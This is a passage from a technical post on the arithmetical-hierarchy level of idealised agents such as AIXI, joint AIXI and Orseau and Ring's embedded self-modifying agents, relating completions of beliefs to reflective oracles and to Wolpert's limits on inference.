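Suppose an environment lets the agent choose a number n through its actions, then runs program n and outputs the result as a string of bits. If the program never halts, the environment produces no further output. If it halts and the environment has weight 1/100 in ξ, every completion must give the correct output a probability of at least 1/100 after the actions that encode n. The probabilities of the 256 eight-bit strings sum to at most 1, so some string has probability below 1/100. A machine with access to the completion can find such a string by searching, and that string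 cannot be the program's output.

The machine can therefore always name a wrong eight-bit answer. With a method due to Jockusch, it can shorten the strings by half. Given two programs p and q with four-bit outputs, it names a wrong answer to the question of what both output, which is a pair (x, y) that is wrong in at least one place. There are two cases:

- For some p, y is never the output of q, whichever q we choose. A machine with this p built in can name a wrong four-bit answer for any program q.
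- For every p, there is some q that does output y. A machine can find this q by searching, and x is then a wrong answer for p.

In either case, some machine can produce wrong four-bit answers. Two more rounds of the argument reduce the four bits to one. If a program outputs one bit, a wrong answer determines the right one, because there are only two possible answers. The completion can therefore compute a total extension of every partial computable function with values 0 and 1, so it has PA degree.

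It follows that the table of any reflective oracle can be used to compute some completion of AIXI's beliefs, and any such completion can be used to compute some reflective oracle. A Cartesian agent with completed beliefs can therefore compute an oracle for an embedded one. This equivalence applies to the agents' beliefs, and their policies might still differ in computational strength, though both can be low.

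Joint AIXI allows an even closer comparison. It plans like AIXI, but its mixture covers its own actions as well as its percepts. The same argument applies to completions of this joint mixture, which gives four exactly optimal agents:

| What the agent predicts | Missing probability counts as no reward | A low completion assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts | AIXI: Δ⁰₃ | Completed AIXI: Δ⁰₂ |
| Actions and percepts | Joint AIXI: Δ⁰₃ | Completed joint AIXI: Δ⁰₂ |

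The upper bound changes from left to right but not from top to bottom. For AIXI, it is known that the bound cannot in general be lowered to Δ⁰₂ without a different completion. For joint AIXI, this is still open. In these four cases, the level depends on how the missing probability is handled and whether that lets a halting oracle settle ties. Whether the agent predicts itself does not affect the bound.

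Some evidence suggests that self-prediction is also possible at the bottom of the hierarchy. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes oracles that answer questions only about machines that run for a short enough time, including machines that query the same oracle. Such oracles are computable, and the post suggests that they could probably be used to build a reflective version of AIXItl, but it does not construct one.

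### What has a level

An agent that physically exists in a computable world is itself computable, however hard it was to find. Orseau and Ring make this distinction in a footnote to the first stage of their model, which describes an agent that can rewrite its own program but has limited time and memory at each step. They remark that the definition of the best such agent is uncomputable, although the agent itself is computable.

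Next, they store the agent's code in the environment, which can read and alter it. An external device with unlimited power still runs the code, so the agent may be incomputable. In the final version, the environment runs the code as well, and the agent gets only as much computation as the environment gives it:

π∗ = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ))

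Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ is a belief about how the world develops, and u is the utility. There are no separate actions or percepts. The length limit applies only to the initial program, and Orseau and Ring need it because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

If l is 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 candidate programs. One of them is the best or tied for best, and a trivial program can print it, so the agent is Δ⁰₁ for every choice of ρ and u. Only the general task of finding the best program, given l and descriptions of ρ and u, has an interesting level. If ρ is lower semicomputable and u is computable, the proofs for AIXI also apply here, and they show that finding a solution within ε of the best is Δ⁰₂ and finding an exact solution, with ties broken in a fixed order, is Δ⁰₃.

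The task can require the halting problem even if l is 1. Suppose the initial program "0" leads to a utility of 1/2 at every step. With the initial program "1", the world does nothing until program n halts, and the utility is 1 at every step from then on. Only the world's own changes count as steps, so the wait doesn't lower the utility. Anyone who can choose a program within 1/5 of the best for every n can solve the halting problem, although the answer for each individual n is a single bit.

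The same distinction applies to AIXI. Leike and Hutter require an ε-optimal policy to be nearly optimal after every history. If it only has to be nearly optimal at the start, with a discount of 0.99 per step and an ε of 0.01, the agent can do anything after 459 steps. With two possible percepts, its policy is a table with 2⁴⁵⁹ − 1 entries, or about 10¹³⁸. The table is too large to store, but it is finite, so the policy is computable. However, no program can, in general, find the right table for every ε. ε-optimal AIXI has its level in the arithmetical hierarchy because one rule must cover infinitely many cases.

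A computable agent that rewrites its own program finitely many times can still compute only what an ordinary program can. It can reach Δ⁰₂ only through an unending process of revision whose results eventually settle.

### Costs that a level does not show

Embedding can weaken an agent's guarantees. Orseau and Ring observe that when an agent's code is part of its environment, every agent does worse than other agents in some environment, even in the long run. For any agent, one can design an environment that never rewards it but gives every other agent a reward of 1 at every step. The environment only has to compare the agent's initial code with a stored text, so extra computing power does not help the agent. A Cartesian agent such as BayesExp can be weakly asymptotically optimal because its environment receives only its actions, and no computable environment can predict all of them.

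Agents that use a reflective oracle to predict each other must also use the same oracle, which is harder when they have to approximate it. Suppose two players run the same program that converges to an oracle, but one stops after 1,000 stages and the other after 1,001. The program may have backtracked in between, so one player may predict heads for both using its approximation while the other predicts tails. These players' approximations therefore have to match as well as be accurate, whereas a Cartesian agent's only have to be accurate.

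A low oracle does not make the wait more predictable, since a computable bound on the wait would make the oracle computable. Random bits do not help either. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) cites a theorem by Jockusch and Soare that the complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic are "negligible", meaning that a program with random bits has zero probability of producing one. The table of a reflective oracle is enough to compute such an extension, so a program with random bits also has zero probability of producing the table. Completions of ξ have the same problem, so it is not specific to embedding.

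Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives a limit that comes only from being inside the universe one describes. He represents a device that observes, predicts or remembers by two functions of the universe's whole history: its setup, such as how a scientist programs a computer, and its yes-or-no conclusion. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

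Wolpert proves that for every device there is a two-valued quantity the device cannot infer. The device's own conclusion is an example. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?", but "yes" and "no" are both wrong. The proof does not depend on the laws of physics or the device's computing power, so it would also apply to a device with an oracle. It still holds if the device answers only after the event in question. Wolpert also shows that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his counterpart of a universal Turing machine.

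This limit also applies to reflective oracles. If a machine does the opposite of whatever the oracle answers, the oracle can answer at random and still satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle. But every answer is wrong if we read it as a prediction of what the machine will do next.
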